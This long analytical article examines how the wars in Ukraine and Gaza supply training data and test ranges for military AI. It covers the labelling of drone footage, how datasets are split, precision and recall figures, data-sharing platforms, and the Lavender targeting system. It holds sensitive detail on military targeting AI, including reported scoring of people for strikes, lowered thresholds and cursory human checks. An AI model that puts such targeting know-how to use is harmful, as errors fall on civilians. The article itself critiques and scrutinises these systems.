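# Active Wars as Data Sources and Test Ranges for Military AI

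## How a war becomes training data and a test

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes software that finds vehicles in drone video, steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, sorts intercepted messages and proposes what to strike. Nearly all of it depends on machine learning. To train a model to recognise tanks, developers collect thousands of pictures in which people have marked the tanks. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model until its marks agree with the human ones, so developers do not have to write out rules for recognising a tank. Armed forces now take many of these pictures from ongoing wars.

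A developer can use an active war to collect training examples and to find out whether a system works against a real enemy. These uses are separate, though sales talk tends to conflate them. A company can train a model on Ukrainian footage without ever sending the product to Ukraine, and a drone can fly at the front for a year without anyone recording how often it missed.

Three wars matter most here. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, has produced the best-documented collection of footage. Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies train models on it, and Russia's ministry has opened combat data to more than 40 organisations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Since October 2023, the Israeli army has used software that proposes targets in Gaza. In the 2026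 war in Iran and the Gulf, US forces reportedly relied on Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts the programme's history.

### One video, from camera to model and back

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tree line and its crew streams the video to a command post. Soldiers there watch it for what they need that day, and training a model is usually an afterthought. The Ukrainian system OCHI began as a way to show the feeds of nearby drone crews on one screen. Gizmodo reported that its operators realised only later that their two million hours of video could train an AI.

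Stored video becomes training data only after someone selects frames and labels what they show. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, unusually openly for a team that includes staff of Ukraine's defence ministry. They took 119 drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube. Annotators drew a box around each vehicle, assigned it to one of three classes (heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, truck) and gave it a number that stayed the same from frame to frame. Other team members then reviewed the labels. This produced 18,421 frames with 58,897 boxes, about three per frame.

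The team also tried to save labour by using a general-purpose image model to draw the outlines in its training data. The model often traced patches of background and missed small vehicles. A tracker trained on the model's labels confused one vehicle with another 572 times, compared with 471 times for one trained on human labels, though their overall tracking scores differed by only about a point.

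Labels are harder to keep consistent on a larger scale. The Avengers team, which builds detection software inside the Ukrainian ministry, had too few people to label its footage, so it turned to volunteers and private firms. It therefore wrote common labelling rules covering factors such as resolution and season, as the Washington think tank CSIS describes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

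Developers next divide the annotated frames into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set while they work, to compare versions and decide when to stop. They keep the test set aside until the end, so that the final score comes from pictures that influenced neither the model nor their own choices. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) divides 1,700 drone images this way. The Avengers team's "validation dataset", however, serves as a test set. It shares no content with the training data, and for a given type of tank it includes other paint colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets.

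Video needs care when it is split into training and test sets, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a developer assigns frames at random, the test set will contain many near-copies of training pictures, and a model can score well by memorising the background. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, found many such near-copies after random splits of VisDrone, a public collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. When they grouped similar scenes first and kept each group within a single set, the overlap fell by 98.5 per cent.

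Splitting a recording between the training and test sets can drastically inflate a score. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examines software that tells two drone models apart by their radio signals. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.74 when pieces of the same recording could appear in both sets. It scored 0.46, no better than guessing, when the researchers held out whole recordings. They had only four recordings of each drone, and their analysis found that inflation is worst when recordings are few, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The remedy is easy to apply. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026), for example, assigns whole scenes to one set or another. But the scenes still come from the same collection, and if all the footage comes from one war, the score measures performance only on footage from that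 war.

After the test, the model goes onto a chip in a drone or onto a server that analyzes incoming streams. Ukrainian manufacturers can first try a product at Iron Range, a proving ground that held more than 550 tests in its first year, according to *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* from UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet. At the front, soldiers report what fails, the cameras keep recording, and the new footage goes back to the annotators. This loop can be quick. CSIS found that Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network used to detect drones and missiles, needs about a week to gather enough sound of a new drone type for training, after which the team updates every station remotely.

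Footage has to be turned into training data quickly because it goes out of date. In early 2022 the Avengers team trained its models on video from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads that Russian columns were using. Before the war's first year was over, the Russians had withdrawn from the north and vehicles had stopped moving freely in most areas, so the road-camera models had lost much of their use. Drone video had replaced the old footage, and it showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes.

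Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adults' voices can make more errors on a child's. A detector trained on summer footage, which made up 86 per cent of the videos that Kostiv and colleagues collected, can similarly make more errors when tanks are in snow. An enemy can also cause distribution shift deliberately by hanging nets over the tanks.

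### Recall and precision

A detector is a model that finds and classifies objects in images, video, sound or radar data. It can miss a target or raise a false alarm, so describing its performance fairly takes two numbers. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The figures below are invented and assume footage containing 100 real targets.

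| | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 88% |
| Detector B | 70 | 30 | 280 | 70% | 20% |
| Detector B, set to raise alarms more readily | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90% | 10% |

Detectors A and B have the same recall, but an analyst could work with A and would probably switch B off. The last row shows how easily a developer can raise recall by accepting more false alarms.

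Published figures seldom include both precision and recall. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. This is a recall figure, and without the precision it is consistent with both detector A and detector B. An earlier ministry announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, gives only a count, which is not enough to calculate either measure.

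CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook but does not say what the percentage is based on. If it means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, more than 98 per cent are genuine. If it means that the system mistakes 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds for threats, 10,000 passing cars and birds would produce 160 false alarms. On a night with that many harmless sounds and ten real drones, at most 6 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

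Precision also depends on how many targets there are to find, so a quieter front alone can lower it. If detector A runs on footage with 10 targets instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, it finds 7 of them and still raises 10 false alarms. Its precision drops from 88 to 41 per cent, although the detector has not changed.

### Three families of system

How much an error matters depends on what the software is for. Detectors and drone guidance are the largest group of systems in the Ukrainian record. Some detectors flag vehicles for an analyst, who can dismiss a false alarm in a second or two. Others run on attack drones and keep tracking the target after jamming cuts the radio link, when nobody can correct them. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute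 for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

A second family of tools sorts intelligence. Ukraine's armed forces receive more text than they can read: transcripts of intercepted Russian communications, messages from their own units' chats, and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Language software picks out names, places and topics and passes on what looks important. Its recall is hard to measure because perhaps nobody opens the messages it ranks low.

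Decision-support systems combine many such inputs and propose targets or actions to people who decide. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. According to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to pass possible targets to Ukraine, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These figures are again counts, and even recall and precision would not show whether the proposals were sound. A detector can correctly identify a truck, but the proposal to strike it can still be wrong because the truck is carrying civilians. The human check also needs testing. In Manson's book, one officer describes a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." when agreeing with the software.

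### Earlier wars as weapons tests

Armed forces tried out weapons and crews in other countries' wars long before military AI. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Hermann Göring testified at Nuremberg in 1946 that he had urged intervention in the Spanish Civil War partly "to prime our young air force", and that young airmen had rotated through Spain to gain experience.

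The Gulf War of 1991 is more instructive because auditors examined the evidence afterwards. The US Army had designed the Patriot air-defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel it stayed in place for days and faced Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the computer lost a little precision whenever it converted its clock reading, and that the error grew with running time. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours. Its clock calculation was off by a third of a second, enough to make the radar search nearly 700 metres from the right place, and a Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

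Israeli crews had recorded the drift and reported it two weeks earlier. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, and Army officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for so long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February.

The missing recordings also made it impossible to establish how well the Patriot had performed overall. Its project manager put success against the Scuds at 70 per cent, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind that figure did not support it. A second audit later that year, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence that the Patriot had destroyed its target in about 9 per cent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. The remaining engagements were not necessarily failures, but the Patriot's reputation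 after the war rested on very little data.

Machine learning gave the recordings a second use. For the Patriot they would have been evidence about a finished product, but for a model they can also help train the next version, so the makers have a reason to collect them apart from auditing. Updates also became faster. Engineers modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the Maven team made six refinements in about eight days on its first deployment in late 2017. The team had trained its detector on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The detector identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time at first and about 80 per cent after the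 updates.

Manson's account of the first deployment, which she places in Somalia, is much less flattering. Special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use from it, more than half of its detections were wrong. The figures may not contradict each other, since neither account explains how misses and false alarms were counted. But the 2017 account came from the general in charge, within weeks of the trial, while Manson's later one draws on hundreds of interviews. Rapid updating also makes any combat record harder to use, because a success rate from March may describe software that no longer exists in May.

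In August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's training platform, and one of the first pilot projects uses Ukrainian data in a system that turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor. The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, says the system will help protect a British defence site from protesters and spies. Detecting protesters at a British site is a very different task from detecting infantry in Ukraine. After the Gulf War, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) judged many manufacturers' and Pentagon claims about advanced weapons overstated or impossible to verify, and warned that the war's unusual conditions limited its lessons. Developers now have far more data than anyone had in 1991, but most of it still comes from fighting one enemy in one place, so it is unclear how much success in this war shows about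 the next.

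## How Ukraine collects, labels and shares battlefield data

Most of Ukraine's footage for training AI comes from DELTA, the software its armed forces use to plan operations and follow the fighting in real time. A detector built into DELTA now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The team behind DELTA, the ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, also built Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train their own models on annotated frames. As recently as 2024, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) described military AI in the country as experimental and overwhelmingly confined to supporting functions.

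DELTA also records the results of strikes. The ministry says the system logs more than 6,600 enemy targets hit a day. An annotated frame can teach a machine learning model what a tank looks like, while a strike record shows what a crew attacked and whether the attack worked.

### Points for strikes on video

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme rewards units for filming what they hit. A unit submits video of a strike and earns points if the claim is verified. Units spend the points on drones, ground robots or electronic-warfare equipment in the Brave1 Market, the online shop of Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment there in the first year. According to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона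 балів за бойові результати* (2026), the National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points worth $195 million by November 2026, which works out to about $115 a point.

The ministry changes the rates when it wants units to prioritise different targets. It doubled the points for hitting Russian personnel in September 2025, when Russia was increasingly attacking with small infantry groups. In March 2026 it added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, and in April it set the reward for killing a drone operator at twice the reward for killing an infantryman. The latest change, announced on 4 December 2026, gives short-range air-defence units five times as many points for a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 attack drone as for a Shahed-type drone with a piston engine.

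This scheme produces labelled records almost as a by-product. Each accepted claim links a video clip to a type of target and a confirmed result. Crews supply the labels to earn points, and the verification process provides a second check. But each label covers a whole clip, so someone still has to mark the target's position in each frame before a detector can learn from it. It is unclear how many of these clips reach Avengers Labs. The ministry names DELTA as the main source of the platform's frames and does not mention the points scheme.

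Rewards shape the records available for training and testing, because a crew gains nothing by submitting a miss. In November 2026 Ukraine counted more than 51,000 verified strikes on Russian personnel, 23 per cent more than in October, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

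The rates also influence what crews look for. This can help with a training set, since a fivefold reward for jet-powered drones should bring in more video of them if the archive has little. It is unhelpful in a test set, because the mix of targets then partly reflects the rates. Some labels may also be unreliable. The reward for a drone operator is twice that for an infantryman, and the two can look much alike from the air, so a crew has a reason to claim the operator. Laichter gives no figure for how often verifiers reject or reclassify such claims.

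### Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

Avengers Labs holds 5 million annotated frames from daylight cameras and infrared sensors. They show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. Frames from one flight tend to show the same few vehicles in the same weather, so the number of flights is a better measure of variety. The footage comes from tens of thousands of flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. If the true number were 50,000, each flight would have contributed 100 frames on average. Tens of thousands of flights still provide far more variety than any team could collect from social media.

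The ministry's list of targets does not include civilians, civilian cars or ambulances. A detector also needs images of these to learn what not to identify as targets. The archive probably contains many, since drones filming roads also film cars, but the ministry does not say whether annotators label them.

It also doesn't identify who drew the boxes on the 5 million frames. CSIS described volunteers and private firms working to common rules, but even careful people make many mistakes at this scale. A 2 per cent error rate, for example, would leave 100,000 frames with a wrong or missing box.

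The labels let the platform's staff select data for each user. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drone capabilities, told the think tank CEPA that a company building an interceptor for Shaheds needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches. Selecting data this way gives companies what they need while the government keeps control of the full database.

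To use the platform, a company applies through a website and signs a licensing agreement with the ministry. Cabinet of Ministers Resolution No. 310, from March 2026, sets the criteria and the terms of participation. The ministry has summarised four of the criteria:

- the company's owners and managers have no ties to Russia;
- it owns no business there;
- it is under no international or Ukrainian sanctions;
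- it neither sits nor operates in occupied territory.

All four concern who the company is. None concerns what it intends to build or how it will test the result.

The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate and narrower platform. Brave1 created it with Palantir, the maker of Maven, and several Ukrainian state bodies, including a research institute of military intelligence. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that it opened in January 2026 for one urgent purpose, to help interceptor drones find and destroy Shaheds by themselves. It holds visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, made in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

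The ministry credits the Dataroom with significantly better recognition accuracy but gives no before-and-after figures. It also reports that one Brave1 participant can automate 95 per cent of the interception process. That figure does not measure how many Shaheds get through.

### Training without taking the data away

A partner never receives the Avengers frames. It can train, fine-tune and evaluate models inside the platform's secure environment, "without direct access to the dataset itself", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The ministry's statements suggest roughly the following procedure. A company brings a model and describes its task, and the platform supplies suitable frames. The company trains the model and sees its scores inside the secure environment, then leaves with the trained model, which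 consists of numerical parameters rather than images. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting.

These precautions have an obvious military purpose, but they make it hard for a partner to do several things a careful developer would normally do.

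When a model misses a tank, a developer looks at the image to find out why. A net may have covered the tank, or an annotator may have drawn the box around a haystack instead. A partner who sees only scores cannot tell whether the model is weak or the label is wrong. Seeing sample frames would help a good deal, but the ministry does not say whether partners may do so.

A partner also has to trust how the platform splits its frames into training and test sets. Frames from one flight may be in both sets, which would inflate the score. A developer with the files could check for this overlap in an afternoon.

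Coverage is even harder to assess. A partner in Denmark would want to know how many frames show snow or forest, and how well a model performs in a region absent from its training data. To test that performance, someone must hold back all footage from the region, which requires a record of where and when the footage was taken. Anonymisation may well remove both details. The platform's staff could split the data by place and date for a partner without revealing either, but the ministry does not mention such a service.

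The delay matters because Russian crews keep adding cages and improvised armour to their vehicles. A partner cannot easily tell how recent its model's training data is.

The training still has some value. A partner can take the finished model home and test it on its own recordings, as it should anyway. Kyiv could also publish a plain description of the archive, including the number of flights in each season and the rate at which annotators disagree, without revealing much. Britain and Ukraine have promised "joint assurance", meaning shared work on showing that systems are safe and effective, but the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* gives no details.

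### From Ukrainian firms to foreign governments

Kyiv opened the data to foreigners in steps. In June 2025 it agreed to supply front-line technology data to British drone makers, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). But when the Dataroom opened in January 2026, it admitted only Ukrainian companies, mainly because the material was sensitive.

The policy changed on 12 March 2026, when the Cabinet approved what Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called an experimental project to let partners train models on battlefield data, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) noted that foreign allies and companies had been asking for access. In April, Ukraine announced that German partners would get data from DELTA and other military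 systems, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

Britain became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs itself. President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed the agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, two weeks after the ministry had announced access for Ukrainian companies. One of the first pilot projects is the fibre-optic sensor for British sites, and another explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. These projects are not closely related to weapons guidance, but Britain is also considering using the data "for decision support and target identification functions", according to a defence source quoted in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform,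 preferring technology that keeps working when radio links are poor or satellite navigation fails.

Denmark followed in November, when its Defence AI Centre signed an access agreement and the Danish and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a separate letter of intent on AI and data. The Danish ministry wants models that both countries' forces can use, but it has not said for which tasks or by when, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). The British and Danish governments already describe the data as highly valuable, but neither's announcement includes a test result for a model trained on the platform, which is unsurprising so early on.

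### A private collection of 500,000 hours

Buyers can get Ukrainian footage without going through Kyiv's ministry. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that prepares data for the US military, added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone video from Ukraine to its library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*.

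| | Avengers Labs | Brave1 Dataroom | Enabled Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Ukraine's defence ministry | Brave1, with Palantir | A private US company |
| Content | 5 million annotated frames of ground and air targets | Visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets | More than 500,000 hours of labelled drone video |
| Users | Licensed companies; British and Danish partners | Over 100 Ukrainian companies (June 2026) | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |

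Hours and frames are hard to compare. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would fill only about 46 hours of video, but the ministry's frames must cover far more flying time, since annotators usually pick only a few frames from each recording. At that rate, 500,000 hours contain about 54 billion frames, and people are very unlikely to have drawn boxes on more than a tiny share of them. "Labelled" may mean that each clip has a short description, or that software drew most of the boxes. Kostiv and colleagues got worse labels when they used that shortcut.

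The company says its collection saves time because customers no longer have to validate the data by hand, but that helps only if the labels are accurate. UNITED24 Media does not report an error rate, who filmed the video or how the company obtained it. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, stresses that the footage is real, not simulated. This is an advantage over synthetic images, but real footage can still be labeled incorrectly.

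### The claim that AI detects 70 per cent of targets

In its August announcement about Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian ministry claimed 70 per cent recall for the detector in DELTA. It did not define what counts as a target or describe any test. Antoniuk and Rozouvan both attribute the figure to the ministry, so their reports are not independent support for it.

It is not clear what the 70 per cent is a share of. It might be a share of everything visible in the video, which people could measure only by watching a sample of streams and marking every target, including the half-hidden ones. It would be easier to compare the software's detections with the targets that soldiers had already reported, but this would leave out any target that both had missed, so the result would probably be too high. Or the figure may come from a test set of selected frames, where targets are often easier to see than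 in an ordinary stream. It cannot be a share of all the Russian soldiers and vehicles near the front, because nobody knows how many the drones never filmed.

Other official counts do not reliably establish what share of hits automatic detection supports. According to CEPA, the ministry has said that automatic detection supports the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day. DELTA records more than 6,600 hits a day. The first figure is about 30 per cent of the second, but the counts come from different months and probably cover different things.

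The figure also depends on whether the ministry counts frames or targets. Suppose a detector has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a camouflaged gun in any one frame, and the drone captures 12 frames of it. If the frames were independent, the detector would score 10 per cent by frame but about 72 per cent by target (1 − 0.9¹²). Real frames are not independent, so the gain would be smaller in practice. An analyst may need only one detection, but a drone in its final approach has to find the target again in nearly every frame.

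An average can also hide poor performance on one type of target. If a detector finds 38 of 40 vehicles and 32 of 60 infantrymen, its overall recall is 70 per cent, although it misses almost half the infantrymen. If Russia then sends fewer vehicles, so that 80 of every 100 targets are infantrymen, overall recall falls to about 62 per cent even though the software has not changed. Russia turned to small infantry groups in 2025, and this alone could have changed the ministry's figure.

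At 100,000 streams a month, one false alarm per stream would produce about 3,300 false alarms a day. If the system also detected 2,000 real targets a day, only 38 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The true share could be much higher or much lower.

UNITED24 Media reports that a human operator always makes the final decision to engage. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes two common uses of models trained on the Avengers data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself on the final approach. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry mentions no operator in the second case, and if there is none, a false alarm could lead to a strike.

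The 70 per cent figure may be accurate by the ministry's own definition, but a foreign buyer would need more detail for it to be useful. For example, the ministry could report that annotators marked 1,000 vehicles in 200 hours of video from March, and that the system found 700 of them with three false alarms an hour. These numbers are invented, but publishing real ones would reveal little to Russia.

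### Who owns the data, and who agreed to be in them

Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister who opened the data to partners in March, called the arrangement "win-win" because allies train AI on real recordings from modern warfare and Ukraine gets better autonomous systems sooner. Britain has promised help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. Kyiv also has a political motive, since it is trying to retain its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the full-scale war, as Reuters pointed out.

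Ukraine may also have received help with missile production in return for its data. In its press release about the August agreement, the UK government highlighted its recent decision to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information on British components of the SCALP long-range missile, so that Ukraine could set up assembly lines. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, treats this as part of what the UK gave in exchange for access to the data. The government says only that one decision came after the other, so the exchange is a reasonable inference but not confirmed.

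Keeping the frames on the platform protects Ukraine's bargaining position as well as its secrets. An ally that must train on the platform will want access again whenever Russian equipment changes, while one with its own copy of a dataset has less reason to return. Companies can reduce this advantage by licensing footage from Enabled Intelligence or gathering it from Telegram, as Kostiv and colleagues did, but neither source offers the ministry's steady supply of new material.

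Ownership is clearer for the raw data than for the models. The British and Ukrainian governments have agreed to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data" and to share the results with other allies only by mutual agreement. Their declaration is not legally binding, and it does not settle who owns a detector that a British firm trains on Ukrainian frames, or whether the firm may sell it to a third country. The licence and the terms in Resolution No. 310 would have to settle those questions. Ukraine also passed a law in November 2025 on intellectual property that people create during military service. CEPA describes the law as helpful to developers and does not suggest that it gives drone pilots any claim to the video they record.

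People who appear in the footage have had no say in how it is used. Kyiv anonymises and delays the data to protect personnel who are still fighting, rather than the privacy of civilians filmed by drones. Neither the joint declaration nor the ministry's published criteria for companies mention the people filmed.

Ukraine cannot get ordinary consent from the people in its battlefield video. No army can ask enemy infantrymen for permission to film them, and removing all civilians from the training data would be counterproductive, because a detector trained without them is more likely to mistake civilians for soldiers. Ukraine can fairly argue that it records the video to defend the people who live there. That argument is weaker for later uses, because a foreign company may use the recordings, some of which show people dying, to improve a product that it sells long after the war to customers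 with no part in Ukraine's defence. Kyiv could limit such uses in its licences without losing any of the military benefit, and it has the leverage to do so while partners still need the platform.

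## What is known about Israel, the United States and Russia

Israel, the United States and Russia disclose much less about their battlefield data than Ukraine, whose defence ministry talks about its data because it wants partners. Most of what outsiders know about the three countries comes from journalists, officials who spoke to them anonymously and official replies, which vary in reliability. A public lecture by the officer in charge of a project is strong evidence that the project exists. Agreement among anonymous insiders about a procedure is also good evidence, but it is weaker if one newsroom found and interviewed them all. An official denial is stronger evidence when it addresses the specific claim than when it only describes the rules soldiers should follow.

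### How Lavender reportedly scored people

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, describes a program that the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relies mainly on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of such systems.

By their account, the army held surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers trained the program on records of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics set them apart. It then rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.

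The officers did not list the characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Civilians in a war zone also change phones and addresses often. One officer said Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. If developers chose such characteristics from peacetime data, the war would have made ordinary people look more like militants, a case of distribution shift.

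The labels may also have been poor. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on those examples will give high ratings to other people whose phone contacts resemble a civil defence worker's.

Another Israeli system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposes buildings as targets. An analyst can compare a proposed building with recent images of it. A proposed person is harder to check because the rating depends on correctly linking a phone to a name and the name to a man. One senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's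 home, so a mistake about who was using a phone could lead to a strike on a house full of people.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. On a page updated in October 2026, it maintains that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that an entry in it can never be the sole basis for an attack (IDF, 2024). It says an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised officer must approve it and a commander decides whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

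That last denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage and slides obtained by +972, he describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people take the final decisions. He also said the system had helped to identify missile squad commanders in 2021. The lecture is strong evidence that the army had a system of this type.

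The evidence on how little the officers checked is good but less solid, because it comes from anonymous people in a single investigation. The army mostly responds by describing its directives, which soldiers can break. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' accounts also differ on timing. Several said that the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while one said that mass strikes on junior militants happened only in the first week or two. So it is unclear how many people the army killed based on these ratings.

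### What the reported accuracy check implies

The officers said that before giving that approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, which B. described as the peak. The army denies that any such kill list existed.

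The 90 per cent is a precision figure, meaning the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. If it held at the peak, Lavender had flagged 33,300 people correctly and 3,700 wrongly. The figure is based on a sample of several hundred, so it could be somewhat off by chance. If the sample had 300 people, the number wrongly flagged could plausibly have been from about 2,500 to 5,000.

As with Zvook's false-positive rate, the result looks far better when the percentage is calculated from all harmless cases. Gaza had roughly 2.26 million residents who were not militants, and 3,700 is about 0.16 per cent of them.

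The check does not measure recall, because staff sampled only people whom Lavender had flagged. If the armed groups had 40,000 members, 33,300 correct flags would mean a recall of 83 per cent. With 60,000 members, recall would be 56 per cent. To estimate how many members Lavender missed, staff would also have had to examine people below the threshold. If it had missed 10,000, a simple random sample of 500 unflagged residents would have included only about two of them. Staff could have found more by sampling heavily just below the threshold, but none of the officers mentioned such a check.

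Even the precision figure depends on how staff decided who was a militant. They presumably looked at intelligence files, which may have contained the same phone records that Lavender used to produce its rating. If a file linked a phone to the wrong man, Lavender and the person checking it would make the same mistake, and the checker would record the result as correct. The true error rate could then have been higher than 10 per cent.

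A check like this also applies only to the threshold in use when staff made it. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." If the ratings are informative, people with lower ratings are less likely to be militants, so lowering the threshold should raise the share of flags that are mistakes. The officers did not say how many people Lavender had flagged when staff drew the sample. The split in this table is invented to show the effect.

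| | People flagged | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold that staff checked | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added by a lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Total | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 24% |

In this example, the army could still quote a 10 per cent error rate from its sample, although almost a quarter of the people on its list were there by mistake. A new random sample at each threshold would have revealed the difference, and checking 300 people takes much less work than checking 37,000.

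Changing the definition of a target can also make measured precision misleading. B. said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then listed police officers and civil defence personnel. If staff checking such a list count every police officer as a correct result, measured precision may stay at 90 per cent or even rise while the share of people who take part in fighting falls. The reported sample already measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser standard than the army's own rules, under which a target must belong to an organised armed group or participate directly in hostilities.

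The officers said the only remaining human check for junior suspects was to confirm that the target was a man, which took B. about 20 seconds. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would detect the error if a woman was using a militant's phone, but not if another man, such as his brother, was using it.

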